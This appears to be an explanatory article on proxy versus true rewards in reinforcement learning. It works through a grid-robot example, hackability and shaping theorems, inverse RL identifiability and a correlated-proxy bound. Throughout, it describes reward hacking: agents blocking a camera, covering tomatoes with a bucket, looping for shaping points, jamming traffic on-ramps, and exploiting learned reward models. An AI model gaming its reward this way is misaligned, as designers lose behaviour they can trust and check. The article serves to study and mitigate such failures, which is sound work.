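# Ground-truth and proxy rewards in reinforcement learning: what a proxy can and cannot recover

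## Ground-truth rewards, proxy rewards and what recovery means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act in an environment. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it receives more total reward from later actions. For example, a robot learning to walk gets reward for forward motion, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (Sutton and Barto, 2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*).

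In chess, the reward measures exactly what the designer wants, because the goal is to win and a computer can check who won. Most tasks are harder to score. A good reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else, and several of these are hard to measure. The reward that would score behaviour as the designer wants is called the true reward, or ground-truth reward. Designers usually train the agent on a proxy reward instead, which is easier to compute. Recovery means that an agent trained on the proxy still does well by the true reward.

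### A robot on a grid

A robot moves on a floor five cells wide and four cells deep. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom right corner. The three cells between the two corners hold water, which ruins the robot.

Grids like this are the field's standard toy problem. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes the textbook version, which has 4 by 12 cells and a reward of −1 for every action. An agent that falls off the cliff gets −100 and returns to the start. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, presents a set of small grids, most of which give +50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. One of the grids is an island, and the robot breaks if it enters the surrounding water.

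The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here the cell the robot occupies. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell or staying put. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions from what it observes, and it may involve chance. An episode is one attempt at the crossing, and it ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters the water or has used 20 steps.

Suppose the designer's true reward is 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for entering the water and −1 for every step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The quickest dry route goes up one cell, along the edge of the water and down again, which takes six steps for a return of 50 − 6 = 44. A more cautious route, one row further from the water, takes eight steps for a return of 42. A robot that stands still for the whole episode gets −20, and one that walks straight into the water gets −51.

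Many algorithms also weight later rewards down by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the 50 points for a goal reached on the sixth step count for only about 29.5 at the start. The sums for the grid robot use no discounting (γ = 1). When the return depends on chance, the relevant measure is the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. A robot that takes the eight-step route half the time and stands still the other half has an expected return of (42 − 20)/2 = 11. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which for this robot means taking the six-step route.

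### Three things called ground truth

Researchers use "ground truth" for at least three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most basic ground-truth reward is the designer's intent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models it as a function that gives every outcome a number according to the designer's preferences, and treats that function as too complex to write down exactly. Leike and colleagues go further and say that in real cases the function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that the designer has no more access to it than the agent does. The grid robot example hides this difficulty because it stipulates the true reward. For a real robot, somebody would have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one ruined machine.

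An experimenter can avoid the problem by building a small world and defining what counts as good in it with a performance function, which the experimenter computes and the agent never sees. In one of the DeepMind grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. The visible reward covers only reaching the goal quickly, while the performance function also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved out again. Leike and colleagues treat this function as the "ground-truth" reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts language models into the same grids and reports observed and hidden reward separately. In a grid from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the agent earns 5 visible points for picking up an item that then makes 90% of its actions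 random, and the hidden score subtracts those 5 points.

A performance function is still only someone's attempt to write down what they intend. In one of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent should neither seek nor avoid being switched off, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their performance function imperfectly approximates this intent. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) had the same problem with language models in *Correlated Proxies*. They used a large network that predicts human preferences as the "true" reward, but found that an agent could exploit this network too, given enough training.

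Rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests, are called verifiable rewards. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that unit tests are always incomplete, and that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer. For example, someone who asks for a sorting program wants it to sort every list, but a program can pass ten tests by storing the ten answers. The tests are therefore a proxy for the intent. They may be a very good proxy, depending on the particular tests. "True reward" properly means the designer's intent or, in an experiment, the performance function that stands in for it.

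### Where proxies come from

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) divides proxy rewards into those crafted by hand and those learned from human feedback. Errors that start in a sensor don't clearly fit either category, so it helps to treat observed proxies as a third.

An engineered proxy is a formula that somebody wrote. Suppose the designer penalizes the grid robot at each step by its distance from the goal, counted in moves across the grid as if the water were not there. The robot then gets feedback throughout the episode, and the penalty shrinks as it gets nearer. The six-step route loses 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15 points, and standing still loses 4 points on each of twenty steps, or 80. Walking into the water loses only 3, because the first water cell is three moves from the goal and the episode ends there. The best policy under this formula is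 therefore to walk into the water on the first step. Sutton and Barto warn against rewards of this kind. They think the reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it, since a chess program that earns points for captures may learn to take pieces and lose games.

An observed proxy applies the right formula to a bad input. For example, a camera might decide when the robot has reached the goal, which gives it 50 points and ends the episode. If the camera hangs over the top left corner, a robot directly beneath it fills the picture, and the software mistakes this for reaching the goal. That corner is three steps from the start, so going there earns 47 points, more than any route to the actual goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real case in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed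 to grasp. In one of the DeepMind grids, an agent waters tomatoes and gets a reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered.

A learned proxy is a model fitted to human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last stage in training language models, people compare or rate outputs, a network is trained to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. For the grid robot, people might rate recordings of crossings. Say the recordings come from the robot described earlier, which takes the eight-step route half the time and otherwise stands still. The training data then includes no steps at the water's edge, so the network's scores for those cells are extrapolations. Suppose the network scores them too low, subtracting 2 points for every step on one of the three cells directly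 above the water, but happens to match the true reward everywhere else.

### Four grades of recovery

Researchers use at least four standards, from strict to lenient, for how well an agent must perform under the true reward before they call it recovery.

1. Same ranking: for any two policies, the proxy return and the true return put them in the same order.
2. Same best policy: whichever policy has the highest proxy return also has the highest true return, though lesser policies may be out of order.
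3. Better than the reference policy: the policy with the highest proxy return has a higher true return than the reference policy, meaning the behaviour under which people judged the proxy to be a good stand-in.
4. Better up to a point: training on the proxy raises the true return for a while, and further training may lower it again.

A proxy that meets a stricter standard generally meets the more lenient ones too, provided the reference policy leaves room for improvement. But a proxy can meet a lenient standard and fail a stricter one, as four simple policies on the grid are enough to show. The table includes one more engineered proxy, which gives +50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. Its author forgot to add a penalty for drowning, so a step into the water gets the same −1 as any other.

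| Policy | True reward | Formula without the water | Network fitted to ratings | Distance formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-step route | 44 | 44 | 38 | −15 |
| Eight-step route | 42 | 42 | 42 | −26 |
| Standing still | −20 | −20 | −20 | −80 |
| Into the water | −51 | −1 | −51 | −3 |

Doubling every true reward would preserve the ranking of all policies. None of the three proxies in the table does. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they order all policies alike, and they also define a looser condition that tolerates ties. Writing J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under the two functions, the pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

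J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if some change of policy counts as an improvement by one and a loss by the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone never reverses the owner's preferences. A reward for the attic alone does, because cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0. Even the unhackable version has a gap, though: a robot that leaves the kitchen dirty gets full marks.

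The formula without the water reverses the order of standing still and drowning, so it does not recover the true ranking. Its best policy is still the six-step route, as it is under the true reward, but that helps only if training finds that route. Skalse and colleagues note that convergence to inferior policies is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. A grid robot that has not yet found the goal has only bad options to learn from, and this formula scores drowning (−1) above standing still (−20).

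With the network fitted to ratings, the best policy changes to the eight-step route. Its true return is 42, short of the possible 44 but far above the 11 of the robot in the recordings. That robot's policy is the reference policy here, a term that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses for what Laidlaw and colleagues call the base policy. The comparison with it comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' account of how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer might reward average speed, for example, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. They therefore require only that the proxy and true reward correlate over the states and actions the reference policy visits. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

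This is a weak requirement. The distance formula correlates with the true reward over everything the reference robot does, because the step onto the goal is the best step under both, but the formula's best policy has a true return of −51. The network matches the true reward perfectly over the same behaviour and still does not lead to the best route.

The camera can meet only the most lenient standard. The reference policy has a return of 11. Training might first get the robot to set off every time, which raises the return to 42, and then to take the shorter route, which raises it to 44. The camera is correct up to this point. Then the robot finds the corner under the lens. The proxy return rises to 47, while the true return falls to −3 because the robot takes three steps and never crosses. Skalse and colleagues sketch the same pattern, in which the true reward rises and then falls while the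 proxy keeps rising, and cite earlier experiments that produced it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual precaution for a proxy built on samples from an initial policy, which is to penalize the agent for moving away from that policy. This keeps the proxy accurate but also limits how much the agent can learn.

A different training run might find the corner by chance in the first few episodes and never show any improvement. So this last standard depends on where the agent starts and how it learns, as Shang and colleagues argue about proxy rewards in general. The two strictest standards depend only on the environment and the two reward functions, so mathematicians can study them without training an agent.

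## Proofs of when a proxy and the true reward agree exactly

Training the grid robot on its true reward can be slow. Until it first reaches the goal, it loses 1 point per step for nearly everything it tries, with no hint about which direction is better. Designers therefore often add terms that reward progress, which researchers call shaping. The shaped reward is a proxy, and the designer wants it to rank policies as the true reward does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of added term never changes which policy is best.

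### Potential-based shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be the designer's guess at how promising the state is. Then add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms, discounted like any other reward, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

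The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and each later pair cancels the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If every state that ends an episode has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). Because the agent does not affect the starting state, the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount. The full ranking of policies therefore stays the same, which is the strictest grade of recovery.

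For the grid robot, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the goal, ignoring the water. The start has a potential of −4. With γ = 1, each step towards the goal adds one point to the reward and each step away subtracts one.

| Policy | True return | Added terms | New return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-step route | 44 | −1, then +1 five times: 4 | 48 |
| Eight-step route | 42 | −1 twice, then +1 six times: 4 | 46 |
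| Standing still | −20 | 0 for nineteen steps, then +4 | −16 |
| Into the water | −51 | +4 | −47 |

The +4 for drowning comes from the rule that the potential must be zero when an episode ends, whether the robot falls into the water or time runs out. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) states this condition for episodes of finite length. Suppose a designer ignores it and also multiplies all the potentials by 20. A robot that walks along the edge and then drops into the last water cell, one move from the goal, has a true return of −55. It now collects 60 points of shaping, for a total of 5. Standing still stays at −20, so it now ranks below drowning instead of above it.

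Potential-based shaping keeps the true reward and adds a reward based only on changes in distance. The distance formula in the previous section, which led the robot into the water, replaced the true reward with a penalty for distance at every step.

A potential can be badly wrong without affecting the ranking. The potential in the table ignores the water, so it penalizes the robot for its first step up, even though that is the right move. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, that a better potential would be the best return still obtainable from each state. This return is 44 at the start and 45 one cell up. Going up then earns −1 + 45 − 44 = 0, standing still earns −1, and stepping into the water earns −51 + 0 − 44 = −95, so the robot could pick the right action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows these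 values before solving the task, so designers estimate them. In a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, the estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why potential-based shaping is safe. Many algorithms keep a running estimate, the Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that takes its initial Q-values from the potential. The potential therefore serves as an initial estimate, which experience can correct.

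### The loop that earns without end

Now suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal and subtracts nothing extra for steps away. The robot steps up from the start, which loses 1 point, and back down, which gains 3 − 1 = 2. Each round trip gains 1 point overall and leaves the robot where it began. Without a time limit, the robot can repeat this forever, and its proxy return grows without bound. With the limit of 20 steps, going straight to the goal gives a proxy return of 44 + 15 = 59, while making seven round trips first gives 66. The best policy under the proxy therefore reaches the goal on the last step, for a true return of 30 when 44 was possible.

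In an early experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, gaining reward whenever it moved towards the goal and losing none when it moved away. A potential removes this net gain, because the agent loses exactly as much reward for the step away as it gains for the step back.

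Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that only potential-based terms are guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions about the environment. For a known environment, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an added term preserves the best policies under every possible base reward exactly when all policies do equally well on the added term alone. The one-sided bonus fails this test because a robot can collect it by bouncing up and down but not by standing still.

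### Why mixtures of policies defeat most proxies

Most designers would settle for less than an identical ranking. They might accept a proxy that misses some distinctions but never reverses one. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable.

A natural proxy for the grid robot gives 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else, but it is hackable. The expected return under this proxy is the success rate, so the four policies in the table get 1, 1, 0 and 0, which reverses no pair. However, a robot that takes the six-step route 99 times in 100 and otherwise stands still has a true return of 0.99 × 44 − 0.01 × 20 = 43.36, which is higher than the 42 of the eight-step route. Its success rate is 0.99, which is lower than the eight-step robot's 1, so the proxy reverses the order of these two policies.

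Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may involve chance), two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or if every policy gets the same return under one of them.

The reason is that return is linear. To get a policy's expected return, count how often it takes each action in each state (with later visits discounted), multiply each count by the reward for that action, and add up:

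J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · Fπ(s, a).

The counts Fπ depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, A and B, and picks A with probability p. If the true reward is 3 for A and 1 for B, the true return is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which rises linearly with p. The proxy return is also linear in p. If it rises, the proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does. If it falls, any change in policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. If it is flat, the proxy gives every policy the same return. So with two actions, no non-constant proxy can be imperfect and still safe.

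With more actions, the argument needs another step. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. An agent can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which to follow. Any other policy π has the same true return as a mixture that follows the best policy with some probability α, and the same proxy return as a mixture that follows it with some probability β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π by one reward and worse by the other, which is a reversal. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. In the success-rate example, the eight-step route has the same true return as a mixture of the six-step route and standing still that succeeds about 97% of the time, but the same proxy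 return as one that succeeds 100% of the time. The robot that succeeds 99% of the time falls between these two mixtures, so it is better than the eight-step route by true return and worse by proxy return.

A robot that tosses the coin at the start has to remember the result, but many agents choose actions based on the current state alone, so Skalse and colleagues needed a different proof for them. The visit counts of such policies fill a solid region of space. If two linear functions have differently angled contour lines, then around any point inside that region there are policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders. The same argument applies to any set of policies with some volume, however small, so the disagreement remains even among only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies.

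Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does help, because it can no longer mix them freely. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the list contains two policies that behave differently, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. When the first pair ties, no pair has been reversed yet, so the reward at that point is the partner. The cleaning robot from the previous section, rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, had a finite list because it either cleaned a room or didn't. If it could instead clean the kitchen every day and the attic every other day, it would average 1.5 rooms a day and get an average proxy reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic every day would be worse for the owner but get a proxy reward of 1.

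Even with a finite list of policies, the designer can't drop just any distinction between them. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a reward function can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. In each of those 12, a simpler reward can tie just two of the six pairs of policies without making all four equal.

The theorem concerns only whether a reversal exists, and the reversal may be small. Preferring the eight-step robot to the 99% robot lowers the true return by 1.36 points. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and suggest counting only reversals above some threshold. A threshold of 2 points would exclude that pair, but it would still count a preference for a robot that always succeeds but delays until its twentieth step, because that robot's true return is only 30. Skalse and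 colleagues also note that training may never reach the policies involved in a reversal. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

### Which rewards are equivalent

Over all stochastic policies, the only safe proxies are constant rewards and rewards that rank all policies as the true reward does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites the result that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and an operation called S′-redistribution.

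Redistribution applies when an action's outcome is random. Suppose the floor beside the water is slippery, and a step to the right along the edge ends in the water one time in ten. The true reward for such a step is −1 if the robot stays dry and −51 if it slips, which averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−51) = −6. If we replace these rewards with −10 for staying dry and +30 for slipping, the average is still −6, so every policy has exactly the same expected return as before. The new reward is therefore a perfect proxy on this floor, even though it gives the robot 30 points for falling in.

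### What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Redistribution matters most when designers infer a reward instead of writing it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward that would explain a person's recorded behaviour on a task. Usually many rewards explain it equally well, however much data there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards these are. The set depends on how the demonstrator makes choices.

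A demonstrator who steers the grid robot perfectly always takes the six-step route. These demonstrations fit the true reward, a reward of 500 for the goal, and the previous section's formula with no penalty for drowning equally well, because the same route is best under all three. If the algorithm sees every optimal action in every state, all the rewards that fit have the same best policies, but they can still rank other policies differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such disagreement is possible in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. In terms of the grades of recovery, perfect demonstrations give the same best policy but not the same ranking.

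A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern. The usual assumption is that people take an action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the expected return from that action minus the expected return from the best one, and β measures how careful they are. With β = 1, someone who picks one action e ≈ 2.7 times as often as another must value it exactly 1 point higher. We can then infer how bad they consider drowning from how often they steer into the water compared with how often they wait. The remaining ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping and redistribution, which don't affect the ranking, so it is harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

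The same thing happens when people compare pairs of episodes instead of demonstrating. If the judge never errs, the comparisons show that an episode worth 44 is better than one worth 42, and that one worth 42 is better than one worth −20, but not by how much. An agent needs to know the sizes of these differences when it has to weigh a risky route against a safe one. The comparisons also reveal the sizes if the judge errs more often on close calls. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons of this kind are strictly more informative than noiseless ones.

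These results all assume that the algorithm has the right model of the demonstrator, and Skalse and Abate studied what happens when it doesn't. An algorithm that assumes action probabilities proportional to exp(βA) can have the wrong β and still recover the full ranking, because that only rescales the reward, but it can't recover the ranking if the model is wrong in any other way. It can still recover the best policy if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An algorithm that assumes perfect demonstrations lacks this tolerance for error. Real people fit none of these models exactly, so these guarantees are hard to rely on outside a simulation.

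### When the environment changes

Suppose the algorithm has learned a reward of −10 for staying dry and +30 for slipping from demonstrations on the slippery floor. The robot then moves to a worse floor, where half of all steps along the edge end in the water. The true reward for such a step now averages −26, but the learned reward averages +10, which gives the robot a strong incentive to walk along the edge.

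Skalse and Abate give a starker example, a grid in which moves sometimes slip diagonally. Two different rewards both average +1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. Once moves stop slipping, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. They prove that if the new environment differs at all from the original, even in a single state, the demonstrations fit some rewards that are as far from the true one in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows.

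Potential-based shaping causes no trouble when only the floor changes, because the shaping terms cancel whatever route the robot takes. However, it does cause trouble when the discount factor changes. If the reward was shaped with γ = 1 but the robot uses γ = 0.9, the robot can step into a cell whose potential is 100 points higher and then step back. It gains 100 points at once and loses 100 a step later, which counts as only 90. The robot nets 10 points for returning to where it started, so it can again profit by looping.

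These are worst cases. An algorithm that favours simple rewards might well settle on −1 and −51, and Skalse and Abate sketch how to add such a preference to their analysis. The result also requires that the reward can depend on the state where a step ends. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, though some ambiguity from potentials remains.

Another remedy is to watch the same demonstrator in more than one environment. On the first floor, the learned rewards for staying dry (d) and slipping (w) must satisfy 0.9d + 0.1w = −6. On the second floor, they must satisfy 0.5d + 0.5w = −26. Ignoring potentials, only d = −1 and w = −51 satisfy both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove in general that demonstrations from two sufficiently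 different environments can determine a reward that works in any other. They also give a condition under which one environment is enough if the environment later changes only slightly. Such a condition has to exclude the redistributed rewards in Skalse and Abate's proof. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the algorithm choose the environments so that it needs as few demonstrations as possible. This is useful when rearranging the environment is easier than getting more of an expert's time.

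### Ends and means

Learned rewards can also go wrong because people judge behaviour with two kinds of goal in mind. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call things people want for their own sake terminal goals, and things they want because they lead to something else instrumental goals. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for health reasons. A learned reward that confuses the two kinds of goal rewards the agent for reaching a promising position, whether or not that position leads to a terminal goal.

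The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The process never ends, and the objective is the average reward per step.

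Take M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and yields a reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the instrumental state yields −1 per step, the worst possible result. But that state has a high value, because an agent that acts well from there has much reward ahead of it. Its value is about 18.6 relative to the common state, and that of the terminal goal is about 19.8. Let the proxy be 93% true reward and 7% value. Staying in the instrumental state then gives −0.93 + 1.30 = 0.37 per step, while the full cycle gives only 0.20, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay in the instrumental state forever, one step short of the goal.

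Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how the mix can arise when people compare two short clips of behaviour. People plausibly count both the rewards in each clip and the prospects at its end, but the standard learning method assumes they count only the rewards. If the clips last a single step, start from the same state and together connect all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function itself, up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 1/100, an agent trained on that reward gets stuck in the instrumental state whenever M is slightly above 1.

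The proof covers only this small environment, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They identify two features that make an environment risky: high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and promising states with low reward that it can visit without limit. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both. The player has to get past a ladder and collect a key, and finishing the level ends the game. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there.

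The value function is also the potential that Klassen recommended for shaping. It is harmless in that role because the potential doesn't change when an agent stays put, so the agent gets only the true reward of −1 per step. If the value function is used as the reward itself, the agent collects it again for every step it stays. A reward learned from human judgements could in principle come out in the harmless form, as the advantage of each action over the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that the exact advantage preserves the best policies but found that agents trained on a learned approximation of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

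## Proofs of what a partly correlated proxy guarantees

The theorem on unhackability rules out almost every imperfect proxy because it covers every policy an agent might follow. A designer who already has a tolerable reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, can seek a weaker guarantee that training on the proxy will not push the true return below what that policy achieves. Laidlaw and colleagues proved such a guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour.

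### Correlation under the reference policy

Their definition scales the visit counts from the previous section so that they add up to 1. This gives the policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a), the share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a.

The proxy is r-correlated if its reward and the true reward have a correlation of r, with r above zero, over steps picked at random from the reference policy's behaviour. States and actions that the reference policy never visits don't affect r, so the proxy can be very wrong about them.

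In the grid robot example, every episode counts as 20 steps, with zero reward after the robot reaches the goal. The misplaced camera's reward then has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, because the reference policy never enters the corner under the lens. The distance formula has a correlation of about 0.27.

### From correlation to a guarantee

Put both rewards on a common scale by subtracting their average under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the results T for the true reward and P for the proxy, and split the proxy into two parts:

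P = rT + U.

Under the reference policy, the remainder U has mean zero, is uncorrelated with T, and has variance 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the true reward accounts for 64% of the proxy's variance and U for the other 36%.

When training changes the policy, the average of P rises by r times the rise in T, plus any rise in U. The danger is that the agent finds states and actions where U is high, which raises the proxy return without helping the designer. How much U can rise depends on how far the agent's behaviour moves from the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence measures this distance:

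χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

Dividing by μ_ref makes the divergence large when the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely does. Suppose the new policy spends all its time on some set of steps, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. The divergence is 1 if the reference policy spends half its time on that set, 9 if it spends a tenth, and 99 if it spends a hundredth. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

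By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, the average of U can rise by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Subtracting this worst case from the proxy's gain and dividing by r gives Laidlaw and colleagues' bound:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. With r = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the subtracted term is √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6, so the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true gain. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375.

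A worse proxy guarantees less, even though the bound divides by r. The proxy can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations, which is 1 here, so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.5 with r = 0.8 and at most 0.27 with r = 0.5.

The bound is conservative, as the grid robot example shows. A robot that always takes the eight-step route has a divergence of exactly 1 from the reference policy, because it has dropped the half of the behaviour that consisted of standing still. Under the distance formula, the proxy would have to rise by 0.96 standard deviations to guarantee a gain, but it rises by only 0.69. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, although the true return rises from 11 to 42. The theorem doesn't cover the best policy, which is the six-step route, or the worst, which is the walk into the water, because both include moves that the reference policy never makes.

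Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation r below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both returns but no policy gets the bound above zero. For every r there is also an environment in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy. They found no general condition that separates the two cases, so a designer has to train the agent and check whether the bound has risen above zero.

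That check requires r. The designer can compute the proxy's gain directly and estimate the divergence from recorded behaviour, but r depends on the true reward. If an expert can score individual steps, the designer can estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, though rare steps can make this estimate wrong. Suppose the proxy is almost perfect except on one step in 10,000, where U is 50. That step contributes 50²/10,000 = 0.25 to the variance of U, which puts r at about 0.87. A sample of a few hundred steps would probably miss it and give an estimate close to 1.

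### Training with a penalty for departing from the reference policy

The bound suggests a training objective. Dropping the parts that don't depend on the policy leaves

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty, apart from the ban on unvisited states and actions, and a weaker one needs more.

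Nobody can compute the divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate how much more often the agent takes a given step than the reference policy does. The algorithm lowers the proxy reward by a penalty that grows with this ratio, updates the agent, retrains the second network and repeats.

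Developers of language models already penalize departures from an initial model, but their usual penalty differs from the chi-squared penalty in two ways. It compares the probabilities of actions in each state rather than the states the agent ends up in, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows much more slowly for unusual behaviour. If an agent makes an output 1,000 times more likely, the KL penalty on that output scales with the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while the chi-squared penalty scales with 1,000.

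Comparing actions alone can miss a large change in behaviour. Suppose an agent following the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a good state and can never return. After 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of still being there. Raising the chance of leaving to 2% per step barely changes the action probabilities, but it lowers the chance of still being there to 13%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an increase in true reward. A chatbot that gives a single reply to a prompt is an exception, because the reply is its only action and the two kinds of comparison coincide. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers train models over longer conversations or with tools.

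They tested the penalties in five environments, with a reference policy suited to each:

- The traffic simulator uses average speed as the proxy for short commutes, as in the earlier example. An agent trained on the proxy alone made its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flowed freely.
- In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
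- In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The true reward reflects their health, while the proxy puts saving money on insulin first.
- In the text task, a small learned reward model is the proxy for the large one mentioned earlier.
- The last environment is a version of the tomato-watering grid.

The table shows median true returns over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

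| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Text | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
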